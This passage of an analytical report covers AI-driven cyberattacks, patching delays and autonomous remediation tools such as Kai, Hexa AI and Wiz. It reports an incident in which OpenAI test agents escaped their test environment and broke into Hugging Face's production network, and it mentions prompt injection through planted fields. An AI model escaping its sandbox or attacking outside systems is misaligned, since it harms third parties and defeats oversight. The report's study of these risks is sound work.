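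In the first ranking, Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), Claude Mythos led the 18 models with scores of 74 and 86, an average of 80. Grok-4.5 came second with 49. Four models took full control of the network at least once, but only Mythos did so in every attempt when given a stolen password, and only Mythos succeeded without one. The differences between models were even greater on the flaw-finding test. Many models found a flaw the testers had planted in a small program, but only Anthropic's leading models found a genuine flaw in a large piece of real software, and only Mythos analyzed it well enough to exploit it.

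Booz Allen (2026) updated the index on October 28, when it covered 30 models. Claude Opus 5 had taken first place, gaining full control in every attempt, both with and without a password, and three models had reached the top level of capability. The best score by a Chinese model for carrying out attacks had risen from 47 to 70, achieved by GLM-5.3-Flash. People can run that model on their own computers, where no AI company can monitor or refuse their requests. Several American models refused to carry out attacks, but models that refuse will often still help find the flaw that makes an attack possible.

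The ranking can mislead, as The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* points out. Booz Allen tested the models without a harness, the software that gives an AI agent its tools and memory. Claude Sonnet 5 scored only 13 without one, but a Claude Sonnet model rivaled Mythos when Booz Allen gave it an attack harness. Criminals also build harnesses, so a model's rank is a poor guide to what they can do with it.

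Booz Allen also reports that deception and similar countermeasures cut attackers' success by more than 95% in its own tests. The company sells cyber defense and has a reason to publicize that number, but the tests suggest that results against a passive network may not hold against an actively defended one.

An accident in July 2026 showed that these abilities carry over to real networks. OpenAI was testing its agents when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Booz Allen, a model discovered new flaws, escaped its test environment and then broke into Hugging Face's production network. No criminal took part, so the incident isn't evidence of how attackers behave.

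### How much do people still do?

The International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026 by a large international group of experts, found that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences" without human help, as TechInformed reported. In research settings, agents had run irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done and failed to recover from simple errors. The report also stated that nobody had reported an attack that was autonomous from start to finish.

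The finding about reliability now looks outdated. By December, models were completing long attacks on a hardened network in every finished run, and JADEPUFFER's agent recovered from its errors in seconds. The finding may still hold for weaker models, and for attacks on companies with alert defenders, which these tests didn't cover.

Whether anyone has now seen a fully autonomous attack depends on the definition. Clark and Walton largely agree about what happened, but Clark looks at who carried out the steps, which was an AI agent, while Walton looks at who started the agent, which was a person. Investigators did not find an AI that had picked a victim for its own reasons in any of the criminal cases. That hardly matters to a defender, because the attack moves just as fast whoever chose the target.

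The three operations that Trend Micro analyzed relied on AI to different degrees. In one, AI agents handled everything from scouting to theft and the final report. In another, which lasted 24 days in August and September 2026, a person led the attack and used a language model to plan and to write tools faster. In the third, an evidently experienced attacker used AI only to develop tools and scripts. UAT-10147 seems to fall somewhere between these. According to Baccio, it uses AI to write attack plans, work out why an exploit has failed and develop malware that can blind a company's security software.

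Most attackers probably resemble the experienced toolmaker more than JADEPUFFER. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. In 69% of them, users asked for help developing tools, mostly malware. In only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, did users use AI to move from machine to machine inside a victim's network.

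But the share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues, who scored each account on a scale Anthropic devised, concede that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also chose accounts with enough detail to classify, all from one AI company, so the percentages may not hold for attackers in general. The study ends in March 2026, before JADEPUFFER and the attacks on Japan.

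Attackers can hand work to AI more readily than defenders because they can tolerate its mistakes. If an agent crashes a victim's server or deletes data meant for ransom, the attacker loses one payout and moves on to another target. The same mistake by a bank's own agent would cause the kind of outage the bank was using it to prevent.

### Familiar methods, sometimes noisy

Research from around the Black Hat conference in August 2026 supports a modest version of Kai's claim. In its roundup, THE Journal concluded that AI is increasing the speed and scale of attacks without replacing the methods that defenders already know. Stolen identities or misused privileges played a part in 75% of completed investigations. Researchers also reported that intruders took less than 30 minutes to move from the first machine to others, a measure known as breakout time. AI may have helped, but an intruder with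 a stolen administrator's password can move that fast without it.

Trend Micro's researchers reached much the same conclusion about the attacks on Japan. They think AI has given attackers a bigger workforce, but "the work still consists of looking for unlocked doors". This means familiar precautions still work, but organizations that lacked them and escaped only because nobody had tried to break in are now at greater risk.

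Antova's remark to Alspach about noisy AI attacks fits some of the evidence. JADEPUFFER's agent sent more than 600 pieces of code in a short time, with comments describing each one's purpose, and Clark suggests that defenders use those comments to spot such attacks. Anthropic noticed the 2025 espionage group because the group's activity was so persistent, but it did so by monitoring its own accounts, which a victim can't do.

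Other attackers are using AI to avoid detection. The Russian group had its agents rework malware until security products stopped detecting it, and UAT-10147 tries to disable the products. Detection also helps only if defenders can react before the attack is over. If an agent needs only minutes, an alarm that no analyst sees until morning is of little use. This is the strongest point in favor of Kai's argument so far.

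### The missing count

Nobody has a reliable figure for the share of attacks that involve AI. The closest count comes from Japan. *Japan-led probe finds 1,000 servers likely used for AI-driven cyberattacks* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that investigators had found the servers since October, and that JPCERT/CC, Japan's computer emergency coordination center, was tracking 600 to 700 of them. Ken Sajo, an analyst, described AI attacks as still at an early stage and expects more sophisticated ones. Calculating a percentage would require the total number of servers that attackers use, and even that would give a share of servers rather than attacks, since one server can attack many companies.

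Telling whether AI took part in even a single attack is hard. In GMO Cybersecurity by Ierae's *相次ぐ不正アクセスの攻撃元の多くがAIであることを確認* (2026) ("AI confirmed as the source of many in a recent series of intrusions"), the Japanese security company's investigators first judged from a victim's logs that AI was probably responsible. They confirmed it only after finding the AI hacking tool ARTEX on the attacker's server. The attacker had used that server to target about 20 Japanese companies, nine of them in the same line of business. By following the pattern, GMO Cybersecurity by Ierae found six more servers that attackers were using with AI, mostly against Japanese companies.

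Few investigators get access to an attacker's server, and those who find an open one are studying attackers careless enough to leave it open. An AI company can search its own records but not a competitor's, and nobody has records for a model that runs on the attacker's own computer. Even with access to the servers, Trend Micro couldn't determine which AI models the three attackers it studied had used.

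The remaining evidence is the victim's logs, which can make an attack look more or less automated than it was. Chatty comments in the code show that a model wrote it, but a person may have pasted it in by hand, and a careful attacker can have the comments removed. A fix that arrives 31 seconds after an error points to an agent, but one that arrives after ten minutes could come from a slow agent, a skilled person, or someone who pasted the error message into a chatbot.

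## How long do known flaws stay open to attack?

A company can work out how long a flaw left it exposed without knowing whether the attackers used AI. It needs two dates, both counted from the day the flaw became public:

Exposure window = day of the fix − day exploitation begins

If the fix comes first, the window is zero.

Suppose attackers start exploiting a flaw on day 2 and a bank fixes it on day 10. The window is 8 days. If the bank had fixed the flaw on day 1, the window would have been zero.

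If the attackers discovered the flaw themselves and began using it seven days before anyone disclosed it, a fix on day 10 would leave a window of 17 days. A fix on day 1 would cut the window to 8 days, but the bank couldn't shorten the week before disclosure by patching faster, because only the attackers knew about the flaw then.

Patching quickly is still worthwhile after attacks have begun, because more attackers usually arrive once a flaw is public. In 2025, at least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint document-sharing software before Microsoft released a patch, and three more did so afterward, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026). A company that installed the patch the day it was released could still have kept out the three later groups.

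### The average of minus seven days

Mandiant, Google's incident response business, publishes the best-known measurement of when exploitation begins. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates that the mean time to exploit was minus seven days in 2025, meaning that attackers started an average of a week before the patch came out. The mean was 63 days in 2018 and minus one day in 2024. Mandiant counts from the patch's release rather than the flaw's disclosure, though the two often happen on the same day.

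The mean of minus seven days covers only flaws that attackers have exploited, so it doesn't describe a typical flaw. *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (matthewnichols, 2024), a post on Google's security forum, describes Mandiant's sample for an earlier year. It contained 138 exploited flaws from 2023, of which 97 were zero-days. Attackers first exploited the other 41 after a patch was available. Software makers and researchers disclosed tens of thousands of other flaws that year.

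The mean may not describe a typical exploited flaw either. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* reported a mean of plus five days for 2023, although 70% of that year's sample were zero-days. If Mandiant included both zero-days and flaws exploited after a patch, as its definition implies, a few flaws exploited long after their patches must have pulled the mean above zero. The 2025 mean of minus seven days could be misleading in the other direction. It would be the same if attackers had exploited one flaw 97 days before its patch and nine others three days after theirs.

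The *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* from the security company Rapid7 gives a related measure, the time until a flaw enters the US government's list of exploited vulnerabilities. In the latest figures, half the flaws reached the list within 5 days (the median), but a minority took far longer, which raised the mean to 28.5 days.

The mean can also fall without attackers getting faster at exploiting published flaws. Suppose they always start exploiting zero-days 20 days before the patch and other flaws 20 days after it. With equal numbers of each, the mean is zero. If zero-days grow to 70% of the total, the mean drops to minus eight days, even though attackers are no faster. Help Net Security attributes the 2023 drop both to a larger share of zero-days and to faster exploitation of published flaws. Zero-day counts have since stayed below their 2023 level. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues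 (2026), who track them for Google, counted 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025.

CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* reports that Mandiant has to estimate some exploitation dates because victims often don't disclose when exploitation began, or they give only the month or quarter. That makes the change from minus one to minus seven days hard to interpret. The drop since 2018 is much larger, but record-keeping has changed too. jericho.blog's *Zero Day Clock* (2026), a critique of a similar tracker, objects that almost nobody was tracking exploited flaws systematically in 2018. If investigators noticed exploitation late in those years, attackers would look slower than they were. Mandiant was already investigating break-ins then, so this problem may affect its series less.

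The mean is a poor estimate of how many days a company has to install its next patch. It is still useful because it reflects zero-days, which are a serious problem. The three flaws Mandiant's investigators saw attackers exploit most in 2025 were all zero-days.

It is also weak evidence about AI. Kutscher does not consider 2025 a year in which breaches were "the direct result of AI" and blames most of them on human and systemic failures. One of the largest gains in speed that Mandiant measured came from teamwork among criminals. Some groups break into a network and hand their access to another group, which steals or encrypts the data. The median time between break-in and handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's malware as it breaks in. Mandiant saw such handovers in only 9% of its 2025 investigations,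 but they show that attackers can become much faster without AI.

### What Verizon measured

Verizon, the American telecommunications company, publishes an annual Data Breach Investigations Report that draws on many organizations' records. The 2026 edition covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries, according to *Patches take weeks. Exploits take hours* (2026), a blog post by the security vendor Zafran. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) dates the incidents to between November 2024 and October 2025.

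In 31% of the breaches, attackers got in by exploiting a vulnerability, up from 20% a year earlier. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) states that exploitation has overtaken stolen credentials for the first time in the DBIR's 19 years. Credential abuse fell from 22% to 13%, though TechTarget attributes part of that fall to a new category for pretexting, in which an attacker invents a story to trick someone. Mandiant's figure for exploitation is almost the same, at 32%, but exploitation has led its ranking for six years.

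Even perfect patching would therefore fail to prevent about two thirds of the break-ins in Verizon's data, as well as those in the remaining third that exploited zero-days.

In its announcement, Verizon blames AI for shrinking the time to exploit known flaws "from months to mere hours". But according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026), Verizon's researchers think exploitation has overtaken stolen credentials as a way to break in more because defenders are falling behind on patching than because attackers have AI. They do expect new models to make the problem worse. Their data end before Claude Mythos and the other strong models of 2026, so AI may matter more now.

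To measure repair, Verizon used the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has maintained since 2021. CISA adds a flaw once it has evidence that attackers are using it. Verizon looked at how more than 13,000 organizations dealt with the listed flaws:

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Listed flaws at the median organization | 11 | 16 |
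| Median time to full remediation | 32 days | 43 days |
| Share fully remediated | 38% | 26% |
| Share not remediated at all | 12% | 16% |

Qualys, a scanning company that supplied repair records to Verizon, counts each flaw on each machine separately. In Qualys's *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, Abbasi (2026) reports that 35% of these instances were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, so organizations had closed 65%. If a bank patches 890 of 900 affected machines, it has closed 99% of the instances but hasn't fully remediated the flaw, and an attacker needs only one of the remaining ten. This probably explains much of the difference between Qualys's 65% and Verizon's 26% for full remediation.

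Qualys starts counting days when CISA lists the flaw, and by then attackers are already exploiting it. The exposure window is therefore longer than Qualys's chart shows.

Mandiant's minus seven days and Verizon's 43 can't be combined to show that companies are typically exposed for 50 days, because one number is a mean and the other a median, they cover different sets of flaws, and they start from different dates. To find the typical window, you would need to subtract the date exposure began from the date it ended for each flaw at each company, then take the median.

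Repair slowed even though security teams fixed more flaws. By Abbasi's figures, organizations closed roughly 343 million instances within 28 days in 2025, up 59% from about 216 million the year before, but the total number of instances grew by 78%, to 527 million. Part of the growth in both figures may come from Qualys scanning more machines.

The survey broadly agrees with these measurements and supports Kai's claim that repair is slow, but its repair times look optimistic. Since 60% of the CISOs said that a critical flaw takes more than a week to fix, as many as 40% believe their companies need a week or less. Verizon's median is 43 days, even for flaws that attackers are known to be using, which companies should be fixing first. The large companies in Kai's survey may be quicker than Verizon's wider group, and a CISO may call a flaw fixed once most machines have the patch.

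### Where the days go

Organizations fix only 30% to 40% of listed flaws in the first week, and that share "barely moved" in three years, despite new tools and pressure from regulators. Verizon suggests that this may be as fast as the usual way of patching can go. Abbasi says the limits are human triage, approvals and change windows (the agreed times when a team may alter a live system).

AI can shorten some of these steps far more than others. Suppose a bank takes ten days to fix a flaw: one day to triage the findings, one to find out who owns the machines, three to test the patch and five to wait for a maintenance window. An agent that does the triage and finds the owners in minutes brings the fix forward from day 10 to day 8. If exploitation began on day 2, the exposure window shrinks only from 8 days to 6, because the testing and the wait for the maintenance window take as long as before.

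An agent is well suited to finding out who owns a machine when the answer is in the company's records, such as old tickets or login histories. If the engineer who set up the machine left years ago and no team wants it, a manager has to assign it to someone.

AI can also write tests and read the results quickly, which may save a day or two. But some faults appear only under a normal day's traffic or when the payroll program runs at the end of the month. AI can't shorten that wait, though the company can skip it and accept the risk.

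Even a fast agent has to wait for the maintenance window. Companies can shorten this wait without AI. Hot patching, which updates a program while it runs, avoids the restart for software that supports it. For other software, the company has to allow more frequent interruptions or pay for spare machines that can take over during a restart.

Old systems may have no patch because their makers no longer support them. AI can help programmers understand and rewrite old code, but the company still has to test the replacement and move its data. A refinery can go more than a year between planned shutdowns, and restarting an industrial controller during production could damage equipment or injure someone. Even if an AI agent had a patch ready the same day, the refinery would wait until the next shutdown to install it.

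For all of these systems, AI may help most by finding a temporary block. If an agent works out on day 1 which network traffic triggers the flaw, and a firewall starts rejecting that traffic, the bank is protected before the exploitation on day 2. It can then wait until its maintenance night to install the patch. The block has to stop every version of the attack without stopping customers, which is often difficult.

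People who work with Verizon's data disagree about the remedy. Abbasi argues that gradual improvements in staffing, tools or process won't be enough and that companies need autonomous remediation, which Qualys offers. Zafran recommends using a company's existing security tools to block attacks while patching continues, and sells software for getting more out of those tools. According to IT Brew's *By the numbers*, Alex Pinto, lead author of Verizon's report, also thinks companies can't patch faster at current volumes, but wants them to focus on reducing what attackers can reach.

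Pinto's advice also works against zero-days, since an attacker can't use a flaw in a machine they can't reach. Abbasi's own data suggest that autonomy isn't the only thing that can help. A minority of organizations consistently do better than the rest, and Abbasi says this is because they work out which flaws attackers are likely to use and start patching days or weeks before CISA lists them. In 2025, organizations fixed 63.7 million instances before the listing, 30% more than in 2024. But that was only 12.1% of the total, down from 16.6%, so this approach hasn't kept up with the volume either.

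### Few flaws are ever exploited

Defenders can choose well which flaws to fix first because attackers ignore most of them. According to Rapid7, 0.8% of disclosed flaws had confirmed exploitation in 2025, up from less than 0.1% in 2022. The true share is probably higher, since some exploitation goes unnoticed. The growth is less certain. Rapid7 counted seven newly disclosed, high-severity flaws with confirmed exploitation in 2022, while Google's researchers counted at least 60 zero-days that year. The two counts use different rules, but seven looks far too low, so some of the increase probably reflects better recording.

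Security teams have two main ways to decide which flaws to fix first. Lists such as CISA's catalog are reliable because they include only flaws that attackers have already exploited, but that makes them too late for the first victims. Probability scores are meant to identify flaws before attackers exploit them. The most widely used, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), estimates the chance that someone will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. Suppose a team has time to fix either one flaw with a score of 50% or a hundred flaws with scores of 0.1% each. The expected number of exploited flaws is 0.5 for the single flaw and 0.1 for the hundred combined, so the team should fix the single flaw first, even if the hundred have higher severity ratings.

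EPSS scores estimate how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw somewhere in the world, not on one company's network, so they don't replace triage. For example, a flaw with a high score may be on a machine with no internet connection.

Many of the flaws that attackers use are old. In Verizon's analysis, 48% of the flaws in CISA's catalog are under almost constant attack, and four out of five of those entered the public register of vulnerabilities before 2024. How quickly AI can produce an exploit hardly matters for these older flaws, because exploits for them have existed for years. A machine that still has one of them already has an exposure window of hundreds of days.

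A company's average patching speed can be misleading. Imagine two teams that each face 1,000 flaws, of which attackers will exploit eight. Team A fixes the 992 harmless flaws in 5 days and the eight dangerous ones in 60, for an average of 5.4 days. Team B fixes the dangerous ones in a day and the rest in 60, for an average of 59.5. Team B is much safer, even though its average is eleven times as long. Nobody knows in advance which eight flaws attackers will exploit, so a real team would have to fix several dozen likely candidates quickly to catch most of the eight.

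Unfinished repairs make the average even less reliable. The research firm Cyentia warns that mean time to remediate is difficult to calculate and that most people who quote it don't explain how they calculated it. One difficulty is that an open flaw has no repair time yet. If a team fixes nine of ten flaws in nine days each and never fixes the tenth, the average over completed repairs is still nine days. Qualys reports a median of nine days from detection to closure, even though 35% of instances were still open 28 days after CISA's listing. The share still open after a week, a month and three months is a more reliable measure because it includes unfixed flaws.

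### Official deadlines and advice

On June 10, 2026, CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which gives US federal agencies short deadlines to fix high-risk flaws and lets them put off low-risk ones. CISA sorts flaws by whether the machine is exposed to the public, whether the flaw is in the catalog, whether attackers can automate the exploit, and how much control the exploit gives them.

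If a flaw meets all four conditions, the agency has three days to fix it, according to *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), a summary from the law firm Wiley. The agency must also carry out "forensic triage", looking for signs that attackers have already used the flaw, because a patch doesn't remove an attacker who got in before it was installed.

The three-day deadline is far shorter than Verizon's median of 43 days, but it covers few flaws. The email security company Paubox reports that CISA analyzed one large agency and found that only 1% of its flaws had the three-day deadline, while 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. Agencies have until December 7, 2026, to adopt the new timelines. FedRAMP (2026), the program that approves cloud services for federal use, will make its matching rules mandatory by the same date. The directive doesn't bind private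 companies, but CISA "strongly encourages" them to do something similar, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects AI to uncover so many flaws that software makers will release a "patch wave". In Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled "Vulnerability Patch Wave"*, the agency's Ollie Whitehouse urges security teams to start with the devices at the edge of their networks and then work inward. According to SQ Magazine, the NCSC's general rule is to "update by default", installing updates as soon as possible and ideally automatically. If attackers are already exploiting a critical flaw, organizations should patch immediately, especially on systems that face the internet. Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC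 warns* adds that the NCSC makes exceptions for safety-critical systems and wants organizations to replace unsupported technology or bring it back into support.

Singapore's Cyber Security Agency published its *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (AD-2026-004) on April 15, 2026. The advisory sets no deadline in days, but it tells organizations to treat high-severity and critical flaws as urgent incidents rather than routine maintenance, simplify approvals, test patches for compatibility in advance and automate their installation where feasible. The British and Singaporean agencies both want patches installed automatically, which a script can do. Kai goes further and wants software that also decides what to fix and how.

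Much of the Singaporean advisory covers other precautions, including multi-factor authentication, removing unnecessary access rights and dividing networks so that an intruder can't move around freely. These limit the damage even before a patch exists.

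## How does an autonomous defense system work?

Kai designed its platform to run the whole cycle of vulnerability management, from collecting scanner results to confirming that a repair worked. The steps below come from Anthropic's case study, but the example illustrating them is invented.

The bank with 40,000 machines has a web service where customers upload documents for loan applications. The service reads those documents with an open-source library whose maintainers have just announced a flaw in version 3.1. The flaw lets an attacker run commands on the bank's server by uploading a specially made file. Version 3.2 fixes it.

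### From 180 findings to 60

The platform collects data from the bank's scanners, logs and asset inventories, and from outside feeds that report what attackers are doing. Three of the bank's scanners have each found version 3.1 in the same 60 container images, so the bank starts with 180 findings.

Before any of this reaches an AI model, a layer of ordinary programs cleans the data, removes duplicates, checks that the records are valid and cuts them into pieces small enough for the model. Kai calls this layer the harness. Its algorithms are deterministic, meaning the same input always produces the same output. In the example, the harness matches the three scanners' different versions of the library's name and merges the 180 findings into 60.

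Claude handles inputs that fixed rules handle badly, such as contradictory findings and text with no set format. For example, one scanner may report version 3.1 while an old repair ticket records that somebody replaced the library by hand. Kai sends each task to Claude Sonnet or the larger Claude Opus, whichever suits it better. Before choosing Claude, Kai compared several models on accuracy, invented answers, speed, cost and how much human cleanup each result needed. The case study doesn't include the scores.

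### Why ordinary code surrounds the model

A model could remove the duplicates too, but it would cost more and sometimes make mistakes. Tenable, a competitor that sells an AI system called Hexa AI, has published a list of problems it had while building the product. A query covering more than 5,000 assets failed outright because it exceeded the amount of text the model could take in. The model also wrongly told users that certain labels did not exist in their systems, after typing an underscore where the platform expected a colon. Such mistakes are dangerous in a security product because users can mistake a failed search for a sign that nothing is wrong.

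According to the case study, one model error at Kai's scale carries through the later steps and can leave a real flaw open or assign a machine to the wrong team.

Fixed rules are easier to test, but they can also be wrong. If the layer treats two libraries with similar names as one, the second never reaches the model, so the model can't correct the error.

Ordinary code is just as important after the model has made a decision. Tenable argues that instructing a model to behave is not a security control, because instructions are only input and an attacker can plant competing ones in a field such as a machine's name. Hexa AI therefore checks every attempt to use a tool against the permissions of the employee who made the request, so the agent can't restart the payment server unless that employee is allowed to.

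The case study describes Kai's layer mainly as preparation for the model. It attributes access controls and monitoring to Amazon Bedrock, the cloud service through which Kai uses Claude. It says little about what would stop a bad action before it is carried out, which a prospective customer should ask about first.

### Investigating and scoring

Kai's agents now compare the 60 findings with the rest of the data. Suppose only four of the 60 images are running, and the rest are old copies that nobody has deleted. Three of the four belong to internal services that use the library only to write documents, never to read them, so the flawed code doesn't run. The fourth is the loan service, which passes every customer's upload straight to the flawed code.

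The platform then scores severity by whether an attacker can reach the machine over the network, whether they could combine the flaw with others, and whether they could exploit it in practice. Kai's formula doesn't appear in the case study, but Czarniak (2026), in *Demystifying AI Exploits*, a guide from Mandiant, gives a sample formula for the same job:

Score = 0.2 × severity + 0.4 × asset + 0.4 × threat

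Each part runs from 0 to 100. Severity is the flaw's public rating multiplied by ten, so a rating of 9.8 becomes 98. The asset part is 100 for an internet-facing machine with customer data and 25 for an internal machine with no sensitive data. The threat part is 75 if someone has published a working demonstration of the exploit. The loan service scores 19.6 + 40 + 30 = 89.6, while an internal service with the same library scores 19.6 + 10 + 30 = 59.6. A company that sorted by the public rating alone would treat both services as equally urgent.

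A weighted average like this rates each flaw separately, so it misses combinations. Suppose the loan server also stores a password for the customer database. A scanner might rate this as minor, since only someone already on the server could read the password. Together, the two flaws let an attacker go from uploading one file to reading every customer's records. Security people call this chaining, and to detect it, the software needs data on how the bank's systems connect.

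### Where the system should stop and ask

The platform then writes a remediation plan and sends it to whoever is responsible for the machine. The flawed code doesn't run on the three internal services today, but a programmer could start using it next month, so the agent upgrades the library there to version 3.2.

The loan service is harder to fix. Kai's platform looks for the least invasive fix and checks which other components depend on the one it would change. Here it finds an old component that signs loan contracts electronically and works only with version 3.1. Upgrading would mean replacing that component, and none of the bank's automated tests cover signatures.

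Kai's Auto Remediation has to choose at this point between making the change itself and preparing it for a person. SecurityInfoWatch describes the two outcomes but not the criteria. Kunal Modasiya of Qualys describes a reasonable basis for such decisions in an interview by Zorz (2026), in *Patching and preventing issues*. He would weigh how much a patch reduces risk against the possible damage if it goes wrong. In rough terms, the software should act without asking if

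chance of attack during the wait × loss from the attack > chance of breaking something × cost of the breakage

Suppose a review takes three days. If the loan service has a 2% chance of being attacked in that time and an attack would cost $10 million, the expected cost of waiting is $200,000. If the upgrade has a 10% chance of producing invalid signatures and a batch of invalid contracts would cost $5 million, the expected cost of acting is $500,000. The system should stop and ask for a review, even though this is the most urgent of the four findings.

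If asking means a three-day wait, the system can protect the bank in the meantime by blocking uploads of the one file type that triggers the flaw, provided the bank has approved that kind of block in advance. A few customers will have to convert their files, but the bank can lift the block at any time.

Nobody knows these probabilities with much accuracy, and an AI model's estimate of them could be badly wrong. It is safer to base the decision on facts that ordinary code can check, such as whether tests cover the affected function and how many machines would change. The most important factor is whether the bank can undo the damage. It can reinstall version 3.1 in minutes, but contracts that customers signed in the meantime would still be invalid.

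The loan team may also know things that no system has recorded, such as the bank's plan to retire the signing component on Friday. Connecting the agent to the company's internal documents helps only partly. Czarniak warns that such documents are often out of date or contradictory, and an agent may confidently rely on a diagram of a system that no longer exists.

Anthropic's summary of the case study says that true findings were "auto-remediated". Further down, Bolzoni says that for flaws in applications, engineers receive "commit-ready fixes", which are code changes ready for them to accept. At least for those flaws, a person still seems to take the last step. The case study also says that Kai cut the response to zero-days and supply-chain attacks to a few minutes. In that time the platform identifies the affected machines, writes the mitigation steps and starts looking for intruders, but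 installing the fix can take much longer.

### Checking the repair

Companies tried automatic repair before they had AI models to write the fixes. Schwartz (2023) recalls in *The Road to Autonomous Cloud Security Remediation* that it was briefly fashionable, until companies found that changing live systems without testing could break them. Most then chose to risk a future break-in rather than an outage. Banks kept Windows XP on their cash machines for that reason, even though they knew it had flaws.

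Schwartz, who co-founded a company that sold remediation software, proposed letting AI change the source code rather than the live system. The usual development tools then build, test and rescan the program. If the flaw is still there, the model gets the result and tries another fix. He expected this to become practical in three to five years, or between late 2026 and late 2028.

A clean scan doesn't always mean the flaw is fixed. If the scanner only reads version numbers, it will report version 3.2 in the new image while the old copy of the loan service is still running. Czarniak recommends running the original exploit against the repaired code, along with the usual tests, before an engineer reviews the change. For the loan service, that means uploading the specially made file to a test copy and confirming that nothing happens. Czarniak also wants an automatic way to restore the last working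 version, since some faults will get past both the tests and the reviewer.

Kai's case study says verification is part of the pipeline but doesn't specify whether that means another scan, a repeat of the exploit, or both.

### From advice to action

Engineers have long ranked machines by how much they do without a person. According to the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), the practice began with a ten-level scale by Sheridan and Verplank for operating undersea equipment remotely, and carmakers now use a similar scale for self-driving cars. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) proposes five levels and names each after the role left to the person. The table applies these five levels to the flawed library.

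| Person's role | How the work is divided | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The person directs every action | An analyst asks for a list of machines that run version 3.1 |
| Collaborator | Person and agent plan and work together | The agent drafts the upgrade and an engineer rewrites part of it |
| Consultant | The agent leads and asks for expertise or preferences | The agent asks whether the bank still needs the signing component |
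| Approver | The agent acts alone except in risky or failed cases | The agent upgrades the internal services and asks about the loan service |
| Observer | The agent does everything, and the person can watch or shut it off | The agent upgrades all four, and an engineer reads the log in the morning |

Auto Remediation fits the approver level best, since it handles some findings alone and passes the rest to people. But in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, the user may decide in advance when the agent must ask for approval. If Kai's software decides this instead, the customer has given up more control than the word "approver" implies.

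A bank can choose a different level for each kind of system. The actual level can also be higher or lower than the one on paper. For example, an approver who clicks "yes" 200 times a day without reading is in effect an observer.

### How Tenable and Wiz divide the work

Hexa AI requires approval before any change. In Tenable's example, an employee types "patch it" about a Chrome browser flaw that attackers are already exploiting. Separate agents then find the affected Macs, match them to devices the company manages, identify the version that fixes the flaw and locate the right patch.

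The system then stops and writes a proposal. It lists the devices, the change, the time window and the blast radius (how much would be affected if the action were wrong), and warns that the change won't undo itself. The employee can shorten the device list or refuse. After approval, the software creates a group with only the approved devices, starts the patch and schedules a scan to confirm it. Since August 2026, Tenable has also offered automatic checks of whether a patch worked, which run as soon as the IT team closes the ticket.

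Tenable's marketing piece *Implement agentic AI in cybersecurity with Tenable Hexa AI* (Doerr, 2026) tells customers they can build agents that orchestrate patches "the moment a vulnerability is validated". But with the approval step in place, the agent can prepare the patch at that moment and can't install it until the employee has read and approved the proposal.

Wiz, which secures cloud systems, differs from Kai mostly in how it confirms that a flaw is real. Its Red Agent attacks the customer's own systems to see whether an exploit works, and its Green Agent then traces the cause, finds the owner and proposes a fix. A successful attack is much stronger evidence than a score, but a failed one shows less because the agent may have built the attack badly. Czarniak describes this problem in similar tools.

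Wiz customers can choose how much the software does. In the "human-in-the-loop" example, a developer reviews the analysis of a critical problem, and the software removes excessive permissions only if the developer approves. In the "AI-led" example, Wiz's most autonomous, the software works through minor problems in internal tools and opens a pull request, a proposed code change that a programmer normally has to accept.

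Kai's agents can trigger emergency measures, such as cutting a machine off from the network. Czarniak's guide is stricter and would let AI recommend these measures but have fixed, tested scripts carry them out. Scripts are more predictable than agents but less flexible.

### Kai's customer figures

The performance figures in the case study come from Kai, which is Anthropic's customer. The best-known one is that Kai processed the company's 2.5 million findings from 5,000 container images in under an hour. The findings came from software composition analysis, a scan that lists the outside components in a program and looks up their known flaws.

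The case study reports in one place that Kai eliminated 99.5% of the findings as false positives, which leaves 12,500, or 2.5 per image. In another, it reports that Kai eliminated 99.5% of the false positives. If 2.4 million of the findings were false and 100,000 were real, removing 99.5% of the false ones would leave 12,000 of them plus the 100,000 real ones, about nine times as much work for the company's engineers. If Kai dismissed no real flaws, both statements can be true only if no more than about one finding in a thousand was real, even allowing for rounding. More likely, one statement is a careless rewording of the other.

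Under the first version, 99.5% is high but possible. *CAPE* (2026) examined 6,138 flaws a scanner had reported in 30 software projects and found that the projects' code could never reach 43.3% of them. The share ranged from zero to 76.1% by project. JavaScript and TypeScript projects averaged 53.1% because they install many tools that programmers need only while building the software. *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (2025) ruled out an average of 74.4% of findings for a set of programs written in Go.

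*A Comparative Study of Vulnerability Reporting by Software Composition Analysis Tools* (2021) reports the result closest to Kai's. Only 2.1% of one tool's 2,489 alerts concerned flawed code that the program might run, so a team could have set aside the other 97.9%. Kai can dismiss more findings than a check of the code alone because it also considers network access and other conditions. Container images also tend to include a lot of software that the main program never uses. But the share of findings that can be dismissed varies so much between projects that one customer's 99.5% is a poor guide to another's.

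The larger problem is that the figure counts only dismissals. A program that dismissed everything would score 100%. What a customer needs is

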